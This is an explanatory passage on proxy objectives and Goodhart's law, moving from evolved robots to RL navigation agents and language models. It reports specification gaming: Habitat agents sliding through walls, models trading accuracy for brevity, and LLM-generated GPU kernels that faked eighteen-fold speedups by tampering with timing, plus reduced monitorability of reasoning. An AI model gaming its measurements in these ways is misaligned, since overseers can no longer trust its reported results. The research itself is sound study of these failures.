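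The reply is convincing about weights but not about the choice of terms, because someone still has to decide that clearance is an objective and coverage is not. Moshaiov and Ashram (2009), whose work the same review describes, added an objective for passing through set waypoints so that their robot would drive in a loop. Although they kept this objective separate, the waypoints still reflected the designer's idea of the route.

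A designer also cannot avoid the choice by adding every objective that might matter. As objectives are added, fewer controllers are worse than another on all of them, so selection has less basis for preferring one controller to another. If 100 controllers had unrelated scores on each objective, about 5 of them would be on the Pareto front with two objectives, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five. Real objectives are often related, which changes these numbers, but a front that holds nearly half the population does little to guide evolution and leaves the designer with many controllers to choose from.

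## What the robots show about proxy objectives

A designer can't score every quality that might matter, so a fitness function is usually a proxy objective, a measurable target used in place of what the designer wants. A quality left out of the score can get worse through drift or a trade-off.

When fitness rewards only arrival, it omits clearance from the walls, and clearance drifts because all robots that arrive score the same however often they touch the walls. Adding a speed term can create a trade-off. If robots that pass close to walls are faster, they score higher, and selection removes the careful ones. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and clearance is zero under drift and negative under a trade-off.

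Drift and the trade-off need different remedies. A rule that prefers the cleaner of two controllers when their scores are equal stops the drift, because nearly all the controllers tie in that case. The rule does almost nothing about the trade-off, because the faster controller scores higher and there is no tie to break. To fix the trade-off, the designer has to make the penalty for wall contact larger than the score gained from the extra speed.

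El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction. Under their weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and under the strong form it is harmful. In their proofs, which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes very large values, not on competition between qualities.

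### A model of omitted qualities

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the trade-off mathematically. In its model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes draw on limited resources, so they can't all increase indefinitely, and each has a lowest possible value. The robot's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot keeps changing the world in ways that increase that objective.

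If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could spend on an attribute in its objective. That would raise the objective, so the process would not yet have settled.

A small example, adapted from one of theirs about ranking posts for users, shows the path. A robot has speed s and clearance c, neither below zero, and s² + c² is at most 100. The designer values s + c, but the score includes only s.

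| Stage | Speed | Clearance | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Resources fully used | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Highest possible score | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the robot can speed up without losing clearance, and the designer gains. After that, every gain in speed reduces clearance, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. The size of the loss depends on how far clearance can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any limit if an attribute omitted from the proxy objective can fall far enough, provided that every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable.

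The proof's assumptions fit some robot experiments much better than others. It requires an objective that always rises when any attribute it includes increases. Goal-only fitness doesn't meet this requirement, because a robot that arrives already has the maximum score and gains nothing by giving up clearance. A speed term keeps rising until the robot reaches its top speed. The proof also assumes that the optimiser reaches the best score, or gets as near to it as possible, but evolution often stops well short, as it did in the Wankelmut task.

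Drift also appears in the model, though less obviously. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that may destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain. In the worst case, the designer's best response is to switch it off at once. They then assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers omitted attributes only when doing so serves its objective. Evolution under goal-only fitness is not efficient in this sense, because a population can get slower and clumsier without gaining anything.

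### Which kind of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants, and the robots provide examples of three.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy score also selects for noise that happens to raise it. This is why picking the best e-puck controller on only six trials overstated its fitness.

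In the extremal case, selection pushes the proxy into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Average ground speed is a fair sign of walking in creatures of ordinary shape, but Karl Sims's score favoured tall bodies, in which it was a sign of falling over.

In the causal case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, someone intervenes directly on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. In the later generations of the Lausanne experiment, faster Kheperas were also better navigators. When the researchers artificially raised the robots' speed, the robots began to collide. The researchers did this as a test, but a designer who did it to improve navigation would have made the causal mistake.

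In the adversarial case, an agent with goals of its own exploits the designer's measure. The evolved robots don't fit this case because a Khepera's network received sensor readings, not its fitness score, and had no way to work out what the score rewarded.

Drift fits none of the four comfortably, because selection doesn't cause it. It begins where selection stops distinguishing between controllers.

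The clearest match for the omitted-attribute model is the real Khepera robots that van Leeuwen and colleagues scored on wheel speed. Many of them drove straight into walls, probably because turning away lowered their scores. Trianni and López-Ibáñez's fast robots that ignored obstacles are a near match, but their score included clearance and gave it too little weight.

Some striking failures fit neither account. The coverage robots that jammed in the labyrinths lost points for it, so evolution had failed to find better behaviour. The Hoppers that stood still and the Wankelmut agents that parked were collecting points for something the designer had meant only as a step towards the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case very like the parked agents, in which an agent can collect a large reward at its final goal but must then spend a long time in a state that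 gives no reward. If the proxy assigns even a small reward to an intermediate goal, the agent collects more reward on average by staying there.

The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for the rest, because no robot experiment has isolated it.

### Did the robot do what the designer asked?

People disagree about what such failures show. One view is that a robot that bumps its way to the goal has done exactly what the score rewards. On this view, the designer wanted a clean, quick trip but rewarded only arrival, and can correct the mistake by rewarding those qualities too.

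Others answer that this is a general problem rather than a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that giving an autonomous agent a complete account of one's preferences is "impractical, if not impossible". Floreano and Mondada said much the same about a robot that only had to avoid walls.

Adding time to the score is a fair test of both views, because it is the obvious correction. Take a 60-second trial and a clean route of 20 seconds. What the time bonus 1 + (T − t)/T does to a robot that scrapes round a corner depends on the wall:

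| Effect of scraping | Clean route | Scraping route | Favoured by the time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2 s | 1.67 | 1.63 | Clean |
| Saves 2 s | 1.67 | 1.70 | Scraping |
| Makes no difference | 1.67 | 1.67 | Neither |

The same speed bonus reduces wall contact in one arena, rewards it in another and has no effect on it in a third, where the amount of contact changes by chance. The bonus can also favour a shorter route that fails more often.

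This counts against the first view as a practical guide. A designer who adds the missing term has written a new score with its own omissions, and their effect depends on friction, sensors and walls, which the formula doesn't include. But it also counts against the stronger versions of the second view. An omission does harm through a trade-off only if the missing quality competes with something in the score. The e-pucks with a compass took direct routes without any reward for directness. A designer needs to list only the qualities that the robot can score higher by giving up and, if the score produces ties, those that might drift.

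It is hard to know beforehand which these are, and here the evidence favours the second view. Wales and colleagues, Sims and Peter Krcah all learned from the evolved behaviour what their scores rewarded.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three types, all of which have occurred in the robot experiments. A score may include the right qualities in the wrong proportions, like the sum that put too much weight on driving. It may measure a poor substitute for the intended quality, as when wheel rotation stands for movement. Or it may cover only some of the situations that matter, like a maze trial that always begins in the same place. "Incomplete specification" describes only some of these errors, since adding qualities to a score doesn't correct the proportions of those already in it.

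Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a remedy close to what the robot designers did by hand. The designer puts the qualities that currently matter most into the objective, lets the robot improve its score for a while, and then chooses the qualities again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round brings a gain if the robot is efficient and the world changes slowly enough for the designer to react. Evolution under a score that produces ties is not efficient in their sense, so their proof doesn't cover drift.

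### Agents that slid along walls

Touching a wall saved distance in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained navigation agents in Habitat by reinforcement learning and then ran them on a real robot. An agent had to stop within 20 cm of a given point in an unfamiliar building.

The field already had a measure that penalises detours. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) had recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL, as the main measure of performance:

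SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trips, Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A successful trip of 12 metres scores 0.83 if the shortest path was 10 metres. The same recommendation listed contact with obstacles and time taken only as possible extra measures.

In the Habitat simulator, an agent that drove into an obstacle slid along its surface, as characters do in many video games. Habitat then measured the step as a straight line between the agent's old and new positions, even where that line passed through the obstacle. Agents learned to cut corners this way, and some of their recorded paths were shorter than the supposed shortest path. The real robot had a bump sensor that stopped it on contact.

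Kadian and colleagues tested nine agents in matching real and simulated rooms, with 810 runs in all. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. Switching off sliding in the test simulator raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL.

On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 and the six trained without it averaged 0.55, so these results don't show that training with sliding made agents worse on the robot. The six had also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Simulated tests in scanned homes and other buildings give a better idea of how far the agents relied on it. In those tests, switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for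 the agents trained with it and 0.17 for the others.

Kadian and colleagues take both sides of the dispute about specification. They write that "clearly, we are maximizing reward", and call the sliding a sign that large-scale reinforcement learning succeeds. They also call it cheating, and they changed the simulator but not the score. Leaving the score unchanged was reasonable because the problem was how contact affected the measured distance.

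According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), sliding is still on by default in Habitat. Researchers commonly switch it off, but one of the published codebases checked in the study still had it on for both training and testing.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL also doesn't penalise turning in place, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that it doesn't penalise pausing. A robot that stands still for a minute and then takes the shortest path gets a perfect score. The shortest path may not be the quickest either, since it often runs close to obstacles and forces a robot to slow down for tight turns. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric because it combines success with efficiency.

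### Language models rewarded for correct answers

Developers train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and reward them only for a correct final answer. This is close to goal-only fitness, with the length of the reasoning corresponding to the length of the route. Responses often get longer during such training, which looks like drift.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a different explanation for part of this growth. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference evenly among the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). If a wrong answer scores 1 below the average, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Among wrong answers, the method therefore favours long ones.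 *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and finds that a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. The added length comes from the update rule rather than from neutral drift.

Ties also affect language models and evolving robots differently. If every sampled answer to a question is correct, they all earn the average reward, so the reward for that question doesn't change the model. In an evolving population, mutation and chance keep changing the controllers after they tie. The argument that slow routes persist because nothing selects against them therefore applies to language models, but the argument that tied populations drift does not apply directly.

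### Adding a reward for short answers

Long answers cost money, so developers often add a length penalty. It takes two forms that the robots have already made familiar. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives one of them as

R = 1 − γ·l if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

where l is the number of tokens and γ a small constant. Like the time bonus, it applies only to successes. The other form subtracts the penalty from every answer, right or wrong, as a step cost does.

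*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports how the second form, with a penalty of 0.005 points per token, affected a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures, assuming for the last one that correct answers are of average length.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Mean reward, penalty on every answer | Mean reward, penalty on correct answers only |
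|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The model lost a third of its accuracy while its reward went up. Saving 49 tokens added 0.245 points to the reward, and the lost accuracy removed only 0.183. The score included accuracy but gave it too little weight relative to length. If the length penalty had applied only to correct answers, the same change would have lowered the reward. But *Think Dense, Not Long* observes that simply combining such a penalty with the reward for correctness often makes performance worse, partly because the penalty doesn't suit the difficulty of the question.

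A length penalty can also improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models under different length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition problems, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent using about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5 per cent using over 12,000. But the unpenalised version of a smaller model matched or slightly beat its best penalised version. In the successful run, the penalty was heavier on questions the model usually got right. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that a fixed penalty on every reasoning step badly hurt results on hard problems, while a selective one cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486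 and matched the best accuracy of the alternatives.

### What shorter reasoning does to unmeasured qualities

These scores include both accuracy and length, so the closer parallel to wall contact is a quality that neither term measures. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, looked for losses in such qualities by comparing original models with versions modified to reason briefly. One method, L1, rewards correct answers of a requested length. After L1 training, the share of harmful requests to which Qwen3-8B responded safely fell from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent. Its accuracy on questions in many languages rose from 65.9 to 68.2 per cent, and it got slightly better at recognising questions that it could not answer from the text provided.

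A trade-off with length would explain the fall in safety but not the two gains. Instructing the original model to be concise, without any training, lowered the safety figure to 63.0, so brevity itself may cause some of the loss. Zeng and colleagues also built a training method that takes these qualities into account. It shortened reasoning by 19.3 per cent on reasoning tests and reduced these qualities much less, with a safety figure of 65.0 for the same model. As with the robots, it helped to add something that the objective was known to omit.

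*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions, another quality that the reward did not measure. The study covered 15 settings, combining three models with three ways of rewarding brevity, one of them at several length limits. In 11 settings, the reasoning became significantly less useful for predicting the answers. In one setting, however, it became 65 per cent shorter and helped the observer predict them better than before.

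The damage to explanations correlated only weakly with how much they were shortened (0.46) and much more closely with the models' consistency (0.87). Trained models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can predict that. Their reasoning still mostly revealed when a hint in the question had changed the answer, except under very heavy compression. All these figures compare trained models with their originals, so further training on mathematics may account for some of the change.

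These losses have no close parallel in evolution, because a random first generation of robots has no good behaviour to lose. A quality that the score doesn't measure appears only if it helps the score or arises by chance. A language model, however, already refuses many harmful requests before anyone trains it to be brief, and later training can damage that behaviour even if the new score is unrelated to refusals.

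### Programs that only seemed faster

Some researchers use language models to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The task is to run fast, as it was for the walking robots, but a program must also give correct results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, rewarded a model for faster programs and got many real improvements. They also found programs with a reported eighteen-fold speedup that was entirely false, because the programs had affected the timing measurement without running any faster.

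Such results are common enough to need routine checks. For *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated optimiser on 235 kernel problems at NVIDIA and flagged 14.5 per cent of its submissions as attempts to game the score. They had already dropped problems whose wording allowed a high score without a faster program. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) found that, on one part of a standard test, about 10 per cent of the programs from another group's released model were still false solutions.

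Earlier tests measured the gain over an existing program, which has no obvious ceiling. Lin and colleagues instead calculate the shortest time the hardware allows and give a score of 1.0 for reaching it. A time below that limit signals a fault in the measurement, as a path shorter than the shortest path did in Habitat.

These failures resemble the Khepera pushing against a wall with its wheels slipping, because the measured quantity rises while the real one doesn't. As in evolution, the cause can be the bootstrap problem. *Kevin* (2025) explains that when a model is too weak to write a correct kernel, false solutions may be the only ones that earn any reward, so training strengthens them. A stronger starting model made false solutions less frequent but did not eliminate them. Stronger models sometimes improved only the easy parts of a program and left the computationally demanding part alone,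 and the researchers had to tighten their checks.

The comparison with the robots is weakest on how much information the system has about its score. Li and colleagues put earlier programs and their speed scores into the model's prompt and asked it to work out why some had done better. With this information, the model could, in principle, reason about the measurement as well as the program. That would bring it closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant of Goodhart's law than any evolved Khepera. A false speed-up alone doesn't show that the model reasoned this way, because selection among blind attempts can also produce one.
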